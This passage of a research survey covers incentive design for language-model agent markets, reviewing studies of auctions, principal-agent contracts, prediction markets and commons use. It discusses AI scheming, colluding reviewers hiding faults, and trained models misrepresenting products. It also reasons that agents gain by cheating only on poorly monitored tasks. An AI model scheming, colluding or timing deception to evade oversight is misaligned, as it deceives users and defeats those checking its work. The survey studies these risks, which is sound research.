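The two winners in the first example paid 8 in all. An operator who owns the server can keep the money, but a network of equals has no such owner, and its members would like the money back. Returning it can undo the incentive. If five users each pay a toll of 4 and then share the 20 equally, each gets its toll back, and nine agents join again.

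The network could instead share the money among everyone who might use the server, whether they join or not. The sixth agent would lose 1 by joining, but its arrival would raise the total collected from 20 to 30. With 20 potential users, its share of that increase would be 0.5, so it would stay out. With only nine, its share would be 1.11, so it would join.

Two theorems show that better design can't entirely remove this difficulty. In the late 1970s, Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved that no mechanism can guarantee all three of these things for all values the agents might have: honesty is every agent's best policy whatever the others do, the outcome has the highest possible total value, and payments among the agents add up to zero. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a related result for one buyer and one seller who keep their values private, when it isn't certain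 in advance whether they should trade. If both are free to walk away and nobody outside subsidises them, no mechanism can make every worthwhile trade happen, even if honesty only has to be the best policy when the other side is honest too.

For example, one agent may have a spare minute of processor time that another wants, and each one's value for it may be equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. VCG charges the buyer the seller's value and pays the seller the buyer's value. Both then have reason to report their values honestly, and every worthwhile trade happens, but someone else has to provide a subsidy equal to the entire gain from the trade. Without a subsidy, the best mechanism lets them trade only when the buyer's value is at least 0.25 higher than the seller's. It misses 44% of the worthwhile trades but only 16% of the possible gain, because the missed trades are the least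 valuable ones.

Under these theorems, a designer must therefore choose what to give up. A commercial operator gives up the balanced budget by keeping the money, and Ethereum does so by destroying its base fee. In a large market, the loss may be very small, since Thomas Gresik and Satterthwaite later showed that it shrinks rapidly as the number of buyers and sellers grows. The theorems matter most for small groups of agents that deal directly with one another and have no outside party to pay a deficit or keep a surplus.

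### Hidden information and hidden action

VCG deals with hidden information, which an agent has before the deal and the other side lacks, such as how much the agent values a place on the server. Economists call the resulting problem adverse selection. Moral hazard is the problem that arises when the other side can't see what an agent does after the deal, which is called hidden action. For example, an agent may report its abilities honestly and still do careless work.

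The usual remedy for hidden action is to pay for results. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives the example of a mine owner who can't see how hard an employee works. Hard work raises the chance of finding gold from one third to two thirds. The owner gets $2,000 if the employee finds gold and $500 otherwise. At a fixed wage, the employee gains nothing by working hard, so the owner pays as little as possible and expects $1,000. If the owner offers a bonus for finding gold, hard work raises the employee's expected pay by a third of the bonus, so the bonus must be at least three times what the effort costs the employee. With a $100 bonus, the owner expects about $1,433.

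Rauba and colleagues argue that language-model agents often stand in the same relation. One agent, the principal, delegates subtasks to others. It doesn't see everything in their context windows, their reasoning may be hidden or incomplete, and nobody can read their goals from their parameters. If the principal tried to inspect everything, it would save little by delegating. Rauba and colleagues also apply the two terms to scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its users didn't give it. A system that already works against its principal in secret is a case of hidden action, and one that behaves well for now to win trust is a case of hidden information.

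Payment for results, or audits after suspicious outputs, might help with hidden action, while hidden information calls for tests that a badly aligned agent would find hard to pass. But Rauba and colleagues offer no working mechanism and leave such contracts to future research. They also admit it isn't clear what it means for a language model to enter into a contract.

A principal may also have to learn what an agent responds to. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) models an agent whose actions affect a principal, who can offer a payment for each action. Suppose action A is worth 3 to the agent and nothing to the principal, while B is worth 2 to the agent and 4 to the principal. A payment slightly above 1 for choosing B makes the agent switch from A to B, and their combined benefit rises from 3 to 6. The principal doesn't know the necessary payment in advance,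 so it first estimates the amount by experimenting and then uses it.

Helou shows that the combined benefit per round approaches the best possible, provided the agent learns reasonably well which actions pay and explores in a limited way. These conditions are essential. According to earlier work that Helou reviews, if the principal can assume nothing about how the agent responds, its losses keep growing in proportion to time. (The combination of central design and learning agents is also the aim of the research agenda that Song (2026) outlines in *Designing Incentives for Networked Multi-agent Systems*.)

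### Do language-model agents respond to rewards?

The mine owner's bonus works because the employee wants money. Rauba and colleagues respond to doubts about whether agents are rational by arguing that developers train language models to optimise objectives, so it is more natural to assume that models seek payoffs than that people do. But their main concern is that models may acquire goals that nobody gave them, and a reward does not influence an agent that wants something else.

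The evidence on language models' preferences is mixed. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments by Mazeika and colleagues in which models chose as if they were maximising expected utility, and others by Deng and colleagues in which models bargained roughly as theory predicts. But they also cite work by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell that questions whether models have stable preferences. Hadfield and Koh conclude that AI agents are optimisers, but that nobody can be sure what the agents optimise. Hadfield and Koh also compare a reward to a contract that can't cover every case. In one experiment, developers trained a model only to write insecure code, and it also began to suggest that a user who had trouble with a spouse hire an assassin.

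How well the theory fits also depends on how the reward reaches the agent. During training, a reward such as Li and colleagues' difference reward for the Thinker changes the model's parameters whether or not the model values the reward. Once the model is in use, a price or a bonus is text that it reads along with its instructions, and the instructions may affect its behavior more. In Mori and Johnson's tests, agents told to be optimistic overloaded the resource far more often than agents told to be cautious, although both played for the same points.

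An agent that ignores prices still has an owner who pays the bill. The owner can change its instructions, give it a budget or replace it, so a toll may still work. But owners may react only when they see the bill. If the bill arrives a month later, the owners' reactions alone are too slow for a toll that changes every minute to keep the network stable. A spending limit in the agent's account would act immediately, but it is a rule for each agent.

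Agents that don't seek payoffs could also make a designer's task easier. The two impossibility theorems assume that agents lie whenever they would gain from it. If developers trained agents to always report their users' needs truthfully, an operator could ask how much users value each outcome, choose the best one and set payments that balance. But the honesty would come from a rule inside each agent, and any owner who stood to gain from exaggeration would have a reason to use an agent without that rule.

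## Can a market organise the work of language-model agents?

When several language-model agents work on a task in turn, the result appears only at the end. A difference reward would measure each agent's contribution by rerunning the task without that agent, which takes a lot of computation. In a market, each agent could instead buy the unfinished work from the agent before it, add something, and sell the result to the next. Only the last agent collects the reward for the finished task, but each earlier agent has already earned the price that the next one paid for its work.

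John Holland described this chain of payments in 1985 as the bucket brigade. In the 1990s Eric Baum used it in the Hayek machine, named after the economist. Baum's agents were simple rules, each with a condition, an action and its own money. Rules that earned money survived and multiplied, while the others disappeared. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) replaced these rules with language-model agents.

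### Tracing the payments

All the agents in Economy of Minds run on the same language model, whose parameters never change. They differ only in their instructions, their wealth and their bids. One part of an agent's instructions describes when it should act, and another describes what it should do. Each step of a task works like this:

1. The model checks, for every agent, whether the agent's condition for acting holds.
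2. Among the agents that qualify, the one with the highest bid acts.
3. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The first agent pays the system.
4. It keeps any reward that the task pays at that step, which usually comes at the end.

Suppose a planner, a solver and a checker work on a mathematics problem that pays 10 credits for a correct answer, and their bids are 2, 5 and 8.

| Agent | Pays | Receives | Profit if correct | Profit if wrong |
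|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 2 to the system | 5 from the solver | +3 | +3 |
| Solver | 5 to the planner | 8 from the checker | +3 | +3 |
| Checker | 8 to the solver | 10 or nothing | +2 | −8 |

At first, only the checker loses credits for a wrong answer. If the checker started with 10 credits, two wrong answers bankrupt it, and the system removes it. During training, the system then cancels that task's payments to the other agents and runs the task again. Once the checker is gone, the solver's income depends on what the next buyer pays.

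Between tasks, agents pay rent, and new agents replace the bankrupt ones. Some new agents are copies of a rich agent with slightly changed instructions, and others are corrected versions of an agent that failed. At the first step where it qualifies, a new agent bids slightly more than its highest rival, so it always gets at least one trial. Its bid never changes afterwards.

Prices can still rise, because newcomers outbid older agents. If the checker's answers are correct 90% of the time, the solver's work is worth 9 credits to it on average. A new checker of the same quality can bid 8.1 and make a profit, and a later one can bid 8.2. Checkers that bid more than 9 eventually go bankrupt. The price of the solver's work therefore climbs towards 9.

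*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) proposed markets of language-model agents and called precise theoretical results the most pressing need. Qi and colleagues have since proved that the highest surviving bid approaches the value of the work to the best agent. Their proof assumes that the same situations keep recurring, that good newcomers keep appearing, and that an agent's average earnings in each situation don't change. The last assumption is doubtful because those earnings depend on other agents that the system keeps replacing.

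Another drawback of fixed bids is that the solver pays 5 credits whether the plan is good or bad, as long as the solver's condition for acting holds. A bad plan costs the planner credits only if it changes which agents qualify for the next step. The payments therefore reflect the quality of each contribution less closely than they would if agents adjusted their bids to the work on offer.

### What the five tests found

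Qi and colleagues tested the system on mathematics, financial research, scientific research, computer chip design, and the cost of moving data between cloud providers. They deliberately limited each agent. In mathematics, agents could write only 64 to 256 tokens (pieces of words) at a time, and in financial research each had only one of four tools.

| Test | Mean | Best run | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
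| Mathematics (MATH), with Llama-3.1-8B | 43.9% | 57.0% | 51.9% for one unrestricted agent |
| Financial research | 52.5% | 65.0% | 45.0% for one unrestricted agent |
| Scientific research | 8.5% | 20.0% | mean 1.8%, best 5.0% for agents that improve by sharing experience |
| Data transfer (lower is better) | $673 | $657 | $930 for OpenEvolve, a program-improving system |

On the mathematics test, the market raised the limited agents' score from 15.9% to a mean of 43.9%. That is still 8 percentage points below the score of a single unrestricted agent, which could write out a full solution. The paper's headline result, in which the limited agents reached 57.0% and overtook the unrestricted agent, comes from the best run.

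In financial research, the market's mean score beat the unrestricted agent's by only one or two questions out of 20. The scientific test also had 20 questions. Chip designs were scored by energy use multiplied by running time, averaged over 24 calculations, with lower scores being better. The market scored 39.3, one unrestricted agent 43.1, and a specialised method without language models 80.2, so most of the improvement over the specialised method came from using a language model. The market's clearest gain was in data transfer, where a group without selection never got the cost below $999 despite repeated attempts.

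None of these comparisons gave both sides the same amount of computation. The model has to check every agent's condition at every step, so one successful three-step task with 14 agents took 42 checks for three actions. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) reports that the researchers plan to compare the market with single models on equal computing budgets. The groups have so far had only 10 to 17 agents.

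### Did prices or selection do the work?

Qi and colleagues also removed parts of the system and repeated the financial test.

| Version | Mean | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| Without auctions | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| Without copies of successful agents | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| Without corrected versions of failed agents | 26.0% | 40.0% |

Removing the auctions lowered the mean by less than one question, while removing either source of new agents lowered it by about four or five. In this test, most of the benefit came from replacing agents and rewriting their instructions, and the auctions' effect was small enough to be due to chance.

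The tests by Qi and colleagues also provide limited evidence about prices, because the researchers switched off payments, rewards, rent and the creation of new agents after training. Without payments, the bids only set a fixed order of priority among the agents that qualified. Even during training, no agent chose its bid or tried to make a profit. The study therefore shows that selection can coordinate agents when the reward comes from outside the market, but it doesn't test agents that pursue their own interests.

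The instructions that selection produced are mostly rules for individual agents. In the data-transfer task, the agent that requested costly evaluations began with an instruction to act whenever there was new code. Its successors had to run cheap checks first and request an evaluation only if an improvement seemed likely. In scientific research, the agent that carried out derivations began with four instructions, and its successors had eight, including one to compare the number of equations with the number of unknowns.

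These rules changed how the agents worked together. An early success in scientific research took ten steps, with three separate turns for an agent that verified the work. A later one took three steps because the agent doing the derivation checked its own work and the verifiers stayed inactive. The designers didn't prescribe that sequence, but they chose the starting roles and added some restrictions. For example, two agents with the same role couldn't act consecutively in scientific research, and near the end of a data-transfer task, only an agent whose role was to submit the program could bid.

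A market might also let one powerful agent take over. Qi and colleagues tested this by adding an agent with all four tools to the financial task. It multiplied briefly, then fell back to a single copy while the specialists grew in number. The researchers think its instructions became too general for it to compete with a specialist on any one step.

### What happens when agents bid for profit?

In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) object that the agents in Economy of Minds "are not economic actors". In their own market, agents also buy and resell unfinished work, but each one learns how much to bid. If an agent expects to spend 1 credit on a piece of work and resell it for 8, the work is worth 7 to it. Bidding 7 would leave no profit, so it might bid 6 to make a profit of 1, but a rival might then outbid it. A small neural network attached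 to each agent, rather than the language model, learns from past auctions how to make this choice.

Chang and colleagues proved in 2020 that selfish bidding in such a chain can produce the best possible sequence of actions if every agent has an exact clone to bid against. But an agent and its clone both bid the full value, which leaves no profit, so no owner would want to create such a competitor or pay to take part.

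Gemp and colleagues first tested a market without competition. Their agents translated between pairs of languages, and a completed translation paid $1. With only one agent for each pair, many agents had no rivals and learned to bid almost nothing. The agents that sold to them couldn't cover their costs and went bankrupt. Each bankruptcy left more agents without rivals, until the whole market failed. Adding competitors with slightly different costs restored the market, although two of the four learning methods needed four agents per pair instead of two.

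Economy of Minds could have the same problem. Under its rule for new bids, a newcomer without rivals starts with a bid close to zero, so the agent it buys from earns almost nothing, even for good work.

With enough competition, the agents in Gemp and colleagues' market answered questions about fictional companies, using four separate collections of documents. Gemp and colleagues also tested the market on HotpotQA, where the agents have to find two relevant paragraphs among ten. All the agents used the smaller of two Gemini models.

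| Method | Company questions | Cost per task | HotpotQA | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model alone | 48.4% | 0.035¢ | 84.8% | 0.042¢ |
| Market, bids learned from wins and losses | 73.4% | 0.102¢ | 85.0% | 0.344¢ |
| Market, bids learned from profit | 40.0% | 0.053¢ | 58.0% | 0.292¢ |
| Larger model alone | 78.8% | 1.060¢ | 91.2% | 1.677¢ |

On the company questions, the better market came close to the larger model at a tenth of the cost. On HotpotQA it only matched the smaller model, at eight times the cost. The method of learning to bid made more difference than having a market. In the third row, agents used a standard learning method that adjusts bids directly according to profit, and the market did worse than a single small model. Gemp and colleagues explain that profits shrank as competition grew, so even winning with a higher bid looked like a bad result compared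 with earlier profits. The agents therefore kept bidding too low. (The same method worked on competition mathematics, where a market scored 74.8% and a central controller 72.6%.)

The market also relied on a central assessor, a language model that scored every agent from 0 to 10 on how useful it would be at that point. For the company questions, the agents based their bids on these scores and never saw the text. The assessor was instructed to give the agent that writes the answer a score of 0 or 1 while facts were missing, so a central rule set an important part of the order of work. The single agents had no assessor, which may account for some of the market's advantage, but the assessor can't explain all of it, because the market in the third row had one too.

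### Who decides whether the work is good?

In Economy of Minds and Gemp and colleagues' market, the reward for an answer depends on an outside test. Agents that work for different owners and hire one another may have no such test. Liu, Shang and Jin (2026), in *When Agent Markets Arrive*, built a market called Diagon to study this case. It had 25 agents from five model families, and each agent started with $1 and one of five skill sets.

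In each round, every agent posted two tasks and could bid on tasks posted by others. A bid included a price and a short proposal. The agent that posted the task, the buyer, chose a winner, which then picked a model to do the work. After inspecting the result, the buyer paid between half and all of the price. Both agents' records showed the payment, so a buyer that often underpaid also got a bad reputation. Every six rounds, the system removed the poorest agent and copied the richest, but the copy started without a reputation.

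After 24 rounds, agents in the market had 3.2 times the wealth of agents that had to do all their own tasks. Average work quality rose much less, from 0.46 to 0.55. Some of the extra wealth may come from the different payment rules. Agents that worked alone were paid according to a test of their results, while contractors in the market got at least half the price even for poor work.

The gain also depends on how much the tasks pay. A task that costs 2 cents to complete and succeeds half the time would pay 20 cents under the basic formula. Liu and colleagues multiplied the payment and the cost of the work by 10, but not the cost of deciding what to bid. Without this change, the overhead of trading exceeded the gains and the market collapsed.

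About 42% of transactions ended in a dispute, and that share didn't fall as agents gained experience. Some obvious remedies made things worse. When agents could see which model family others belonged to, they traded mostly within their own family. Telling agents to be honest led to more disputes than telling them to be adversarial. Liu and colleagues ran each of these variations only once but ran the main comparison three times, so the variations provide weaker evidence.

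Stronger selection also made the market perform worse when the system removed three agents every three rounds instead of one every six. This seems to conflict with Economy of Minds, where selection produced most of the gain. But a new agent in Economy of Minds gets revised instructions, while a new agent in Diagon inherits its parent's model and skills and loses its reputation. Fast replacement in Diagon therefore destroys information about whom to trust without adding a new way of working. Too much pressure lowered performance in Economy of Minds as well, where a tenfold increase in rent reduced the mean mathematics score from 43.9% to 41.8%. (Whether competition also favours harmful behavior is a subject for the next section.)

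Formal mathematical proofs are easier to judge than most work because a computer can check them step by step. *Agent Hunt* (Brown, Kaliszyk and Urban, 2026) describes a market that used such checking to translate algebraic topology into formal proofs. Agents proposed intermediate results, offered bounties for proving them, and competed to collect the bounties. *Market Incentivization for Theorem Proving with LLM Agents* (Constantine, Pan and Ganesh), presented at the ICML conference in 2026, also used market signals to coordinate agents, and selected among them by profit and loss. Its preliminary results examine whether selection makes the agents more profitable. Higher profits would not necessarily mean more theorems proved, since an agent could also earn more by choosing easy work.

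### Can a price settle on the right answer?

A market can also combine what agents know. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell claims about an uncertain event, and the price serves as an estimate of its probability. A trader who pushes the price the wrong way loses money when the outcome becomes known.

*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) adapts this idea to language models. One copy of a model, the market maker, estimates the probability that a claim is true. A second copy, the trader, writes an argument meant to move that estimate as far as possible, and the market maker then estimates again. They repeat this until the market maker's last three estimates lie within 0.2 of one another, or until it has made ten estimates.

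Gho and colleagues tested 16 models on five sets of questions about facts and ethics. The final answer was more accurate than the first in 58 of the 80 combinations and less accurate in 22. Qwen models gained 6 to 10 percentage points on average, depending on the question set, but GPT and Llama models gained little on most sets and lost about a point on questions of justice.

Unlike a prediction market, the procedure doesn't reward accuracy. The trader has no money and gains nothing from being right, since its instructions are only to change the estimate. The improvement may come from giving the model more chances to reconsider, and comparing the final answer with the model's first answer can't rule this out. Gho and colleagues also assume that both copies act in good faith.

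In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) had agents bet on uncertain outcomes. Each agent received a clue about the outcome and divided its wealth among the possibilities. Agents that had bet on the actual outcome shared the whole pool in proportion to their bets on it. Qian published the predictions and the criteria for judging them before running the experiments, all of which used Claude Opus 4.8.

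If an agent puts a share b of its wealth on the actual outcome, and B is the average share across the pool, its wealth changes by a factor of b/B. When two agents are compared, B cancels out, which gives

G₁ − G₂ = I₁ − I₂

G is an agent's average logarithmic growth rate, and I is the information in its stated probabilities. The prediction held to within 0.046 units, just inside the limit of 0.05 that Qian had set. The equation is always true if agents calculate their probabilities correctly and bet accordingly, so the experiment mainly shows that the model can do this in simple cases.

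In the live version, three agents received the same clue with error rates of zero, 10% and 25%. After 40 rounds, the agent without errors held at least 99.9% of the money in all five runs. The equation predicts a similar result. The gap in information between the first two agents is 0.325 per round, so the better one should have about 440,000 times (e¹³) as much money after 40 rounds. The second agent therefore loses nearly all its money, even though a clue that is right 90% of the time is still valuable.

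Wealth didn't always reflect information, though. Qian also predicted that two agents with identical clues would end up equally rich, but they didn't in two of the four runs with a usable result. The agents sometimes bet everything on one outcome, so a single random difference between their choices could ruin one of them permanently.

In Diagon, by contrast, trade made agents' wealth more equal than it was among agents that worked alone. This is probably because Qian's agents bet on the same outcome and could gain only at one another's expense, while Diagon's tasks brought in new money and required different skills. When many agents do the same job, a market may leave one winner, which could then become a sole buyer like the one that made Gemp and colleagues' market fail.

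### Do small changes in pay produce small changes in behavior?

In another experiment, Qian gave 20 agents a choice of 16 places. Place 12 paid the most, and pay fell with distance from it. A separate bonus at place 0 represented the behaviour a supervisor wanted. The agents saw all the payments and earned a little extra for choosing the same place as their neighbours. The theory being tested predicted that the agents would spread out, and that a larger bonus would gradually draw their average position towards place 0.

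The agents didn't spread out in any of the 72 runs. If the bonus was clearly larger than the pay at place 12, all 20 agents chose place 0. If it was clearly smaller, they gathered at or near place 12. With a bonus of 6 and a top payment of 8.4, seven of eight runs ended near place 12 and one near place 0, although the conditions were identical. Qian concluded that the experiment couldn't test the theory, because the gradual response the theory describes never occurred.

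Raising that bonus from 6 to 6.5 made no difference, while lowering the top payment from 8.4 to 2.4 moved all the agents to place 0 in every run. Qian suggests that incentives for such populations either move the whole group or have no measurable effect. However, the agents had good reason to act alike because they ran on the same model, saw the same payments, and earned more together. Crowding never reduced their pay, although it would on a shared server.

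Even so, the result matters for any operator who relies on a price, because agents that all switch at the same point act like the Ethereum users with nearly identical limits, whose demand kept the base fee from settling.

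## Does competition discipline AI agents or make them behave worse?

The markets in the previous section used competition to find the agents that did the best work. Competition might also keep agents honest, because an agent that loses business to a cheat has a reason to expose the cheating. But if cheating wins business and nobody exposes it, the honest agents go bankrupt.

### Rivals as watchdogs

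In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, science-fiction writer and physicist David Brin argues that only competition under rules with other powerful people has ever restrained the powerful, as when lawyers expose each other's errors in court. He says AI agents could watch one another in the same way, which he calls reciprocal accountability. They would be fast enough to catch cheating that no human could follow, and they would improve along with the agents they watched. Nobody would have to list every forbidden behavior in advance, because a rival could report anything that seemed harmful.

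Rivalry would also keep any one system from gaining control. Brin wants to avoid three outcomes, which he compares to feudalism, despotism and chaos: a few companies or governments run all the AI systems, the systems merge into one, or they copy themselves so freely that nobody can be held responsible.

Reciprocal accountability works only if the agents are separate individuals of roughly equal strength and gain something by exposing one another, such as extra memory or processing power. They also need identities that others can verify, or a cheat could return under a new name. Brin suggests that every highly capable agent keep an identifying record on a specific piece of hardware. Other agents could check that record and refuse to deal with any agent that had none. A weaker agent would need a stronger one to vouch for it.

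These identity requirements are rules for each agent. According to Techstrong TV's *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026), Brin wants a mandatory digital licence for every agent. Brin (2023) also agreed with a reader that competition among AI systems needs rules and referees. Brin (2026) expects AI systems will easily understand how to split into independent units but may find it hard to keep those units separate enough to compete sincerely.

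Drexler, who co-wrote the 1988 proposals for markets inside computers, suggested in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that advanced AI could be a large collection of services, each built for a limited task, rather than a single mind with its own goals. One service might draft a plan while others look for faults in it, and none would need control over the whole. This check fails if the reviewing services collude with the one they are checking and hide its faults. Drexler later argued in the post *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that such collusion becomes harder as the participants differ more in knowledge, situation and role, and as more of them have opposing interests.

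The critics also find more faults when they differ from one another. If 20 critics each have an independent 10% chance of noticing a fault, there is an 88% chance that at least one will notice it. If all 20 run on the same model and tend to miss the same faults, that chance may be close to 10%.

Rewarding agents for exposing rivals' cheating can reduce it but probably can't eliminate it. Suppose it costs an agent 1 credit to check a rival's work, the check always finds a fault if there is one, and exposing a fault pays 50 credits. Checking is worthwhile only if more than one piece of work in 50 is faulty. When cheating becomes rarer than that, rivals stop checking, and cheating becomes safe again. The rate therefore tends to stay near 2%. An operator could keep rivals checking by planting faults and paying agents that find them.

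Somebody also has to decide whether an accusation is true, and Brin deliberately leaves open how that would work. Some accusations are easy to judge. For example, a rival that finds a bug in a program can supply an input that crashes it, and anyone can run the program on that input to check. A claim that an agent's financial advice subtly favours its owner would be much harder to settle. If people could no longer follow the agents' work, another AI agent would have to be the judge, and it would need watching too.

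Brin's evidence comes from human institutions, whose members can't copy themselves, and he says he doesn't know whether his proposal will work. The conditions he sets are plausible, but a market would have to be carefully designed to meet them.

### Why selection could favour cheats

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects competition to make AI agents behave worse. Natural selection occurs wherever there is variation, a way to pass traits on, and a difference in success between variants. AI agents meet all three conditions because companies give them different goals and constraints, copy the designs that do well, and abandon the others.

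Suppose one company instructs its agent never to break the law, and another instructs its agent not to get caught. The second agent has all the first one's options and can also break the law when that is profitable and unlikely to be detected. It should therefore do slightly better on average, so other companies copy it or lose business. Dishonest agents can spread this way even if no developer wants them. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential agents will probably be selfish, and that it isn't enough for some developers to build safe agents, because less scrupulous ones will outcompete them.

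*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument and defines selfish traits as those that expand AI systems' influence at people's expense. By this definition, an AI system that helps people build more intelligent but less understandable successors has a selfish trait, whether or not anyone intended it.

Even a small advantage can let cheating spread. If agents that occasionally cheat multiply 2% faster per generation than honest ones, they grow from 1% of the population to half of it in about 232 generations. That takes about four and a half years at one generation a week, but less than ten days at one an hour. Hendrycks expects AI generations to be short, because developers or the systems themselves can copy and edit programs quickly.

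Exposure could reverse the advantage. If an agent gains g by cheating, and rivals expose it with probability q, at a cost to the agent of L, cheating pays only when

g > qL

But q, the chance that rivals catch cheating, varies between tasks, and a capable agent can choose when to cheat. Suppose an agent gains 2 each time it cheats and loses 10 each time it is caught. Rivals catch 90% of cheating on half the tasks and 10% on the other half. An agent that cheats on every task loses an average of 3 per task, while one that cheats only on the poorly watched tasks gains an average of 1 on each. Selection then favours the second agent, even though rivals would catch half of all cheating if it were spread evenly. Closer monitoring of the tasks that are already well watched would do little to change this.

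Hendrycks's comparison of the two companies assumes that customers treat the companies' agents alike. If customers can verify that one agent never breaks the law, they may prefer it, which would make the constraint an advantage. Selection can also favour careful work if careful work earns the reward, as it did in Economy of Minds.

Brin and Hendrycks also view monopoly differently. In Hendrycks's optimistic scenario, which he considers highly improbable, one trustworthy laboratory dominates the industry and shapes nearly all advanced agents. Brin would see that laboratory as a threat. Hendrycks proposes designing agents' motivations carefully, constraining their actions, and building institutions that encourage cooperation. The first two remedies act on individual agents, while the institutions are meant to change what competition rewards.

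### What models learn when an audience picks the winner

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, become less honest when trained to win. (In an essay by Scott Alexander, Moloch stands for competition that destroys what the competitors value.)

In the sales task, a model read a real product description and wrote competing pitches. GPT-4o mini then played twenty customers with different life histories, who each chose between two pitches. El and Zou trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments. In the other two tasks, the model wrote campaign statements from candidates' biographies and social-media posts from news articles. GPT-4o checked messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or news events for false or harmful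 content.

The table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean that training made no difference.

| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
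| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Both models also produced more populist campaign rhetoric and more posts that encouraged harmful behavior. Of the ten measures, only Llama's disinformation on social media decreased. The increases occurred even though the models had instructions to remain truthful. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, but the product description didn't mention silicone.

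In the sales task, the changes in misrepresentation are small in absolute terms. Llama's rose from about 23 pitches in 1,024 to about 27. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o's labels on 88 of 100 sampled messages, so labelling errors could account for some of the smaller differences when problems are this rare. The paper's abstract is also misleading. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, although the two figures come from different training methods, and its election figures come from different models. The clearest case of worse behaviour is Qwen on social media, where disinformation nearly tripled as the win rate rose.

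El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated audiences described by age, income and similar data instead of life histories. The trained models mostly won by larger margins than before, but harmful content didn't increase as consistently. Averaged over both models and both training methods, misrepresentation rose by 18% and populism by 19%, election disinformation stayed the same, and harmful encouragement fell by 6%. So the models could become more persuasive without spreading more disinformation, depending on the audience.

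Real people also preferred the pitches Llama wrote after training, in 520 of 925 comparisons. But they only chose which description made them more likely to buy. El and Zou note that real users might penalise false claims if they had outside knowledge, which could reduce the problem.

No rival seller could point out that the watch case might not be silicone, and sellers lost no later business by making false claims. The experiment therefore supports Hendrycks's argument as it applies to markets where buyers can't check what they read. It doesn't test Brin's proposal, which depends on rivals that can expose one another. However, a platform rule did block some of the training. OpenAI's service refused to train GPT-4o mini on El and Zou's election task because of its subject, but they found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social-media engagement.

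### When competitors share a reserve

The resource in the El Farol games renewed fully every round, however badly the agents had overloaded it. Many real resources recover slowly, so overuse in one round leaves less for the next. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) simulated a shared energy reserve of this kind.

Four copies of the same language model each managed one electricity user for 24 rounds. Each user had 7.25 kWh of spare energy by day and needed 10 kWh at night, which left the reserve to supply 2.75 kWh per user, or 11 kWh in total. An agent could store its spare energy, contribute some of it to the reserve, or switch off part of its own demand. If the reserve ran short, the users bought the rest from the grid.

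The agents couldn't communicate or see one another's actions, and they didn't know how many rounds there would be. They were told to maintain their own supply for as long as the run lasted, and warned that heavy use of the reserve could reduce future capacity for everyone.

With S kWh in the reserve and room for K, the reserve gains this much each round:

rS(1 − S/K)

The reserve renews fastest when it is half full, and not at all when it is empty. It could hold 60 kWh and started with 30 kWh. The researchers changed only r, the renewal rate. The table shows how far below half full the reserve was on average over ten runs for each model.

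| Highest possible renewal per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11.00 kWh | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10.00 kWh | 13.2% | 24.1% | 35.5% |
| 9.17 kWh | 39.4% | 45.5% | 57.6% |

The agents preserved the reserve as long as renewal could cover the demand of 11 kWh, and drained it otherwise. At the slowest renewal, they emptied or nearly emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs, on average between rounds 14 and 20 depending on the model. They needed more than 90% of their grid energy in the second half of the run, so they mostly harmed their own later supply.

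The agents could have prevented this with small savings. At the slowest renewal, ignoring wear on the reserve, each agent had to save about 0.46 kWh a night, less than 5% of its demand. They did hold back somewhat, but not enough. If they had drawn 11 kWh every round, the reserve would have been empty by about round 10.

Self-interest alone doesn't explain the depletion. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely selfish users under the same conditions would preserve the reserve if they valued each round 5% less than the one before, so that energy 14 rounds away counted about half as much as energy now. If they valued each round 10% less, they would drain it much as the language models did. The models may have planned badly, misunderstood how the reserve renews, or failed to coordinate, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. More reasoning cut Gemini's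 average shortfall from 45.5% to 10.2%, but didn't help GPT or Grok.

The researchers also calculated that a planner acting for all four users would preserve the reserve. But that planner is a formula, and no language model controlled all four users, so it is unclear how much of the failure came from dividing control among rivals and how much from the models' limitations.

The reserve also shows why a fixed quota can be fragile. Suppose the agents together always take 9.17 kWh a round, which is what a half-full reserve of 30 kWh gains at the slowest renewal. If a disturbance lowers the reserve to 28 kWh, it gains only 9.12 kWh and keeps shrinking every round. If the agents instead took about 31% of whatever the reserve held, they would take only 8.55 kWh, and the reserve would recover. A charge that rose as the reserve fell could have a similar effect without a quota for each agent, but only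 if the agents reacted to it. The experiment didn't include such a charge.

### When priority is for sale

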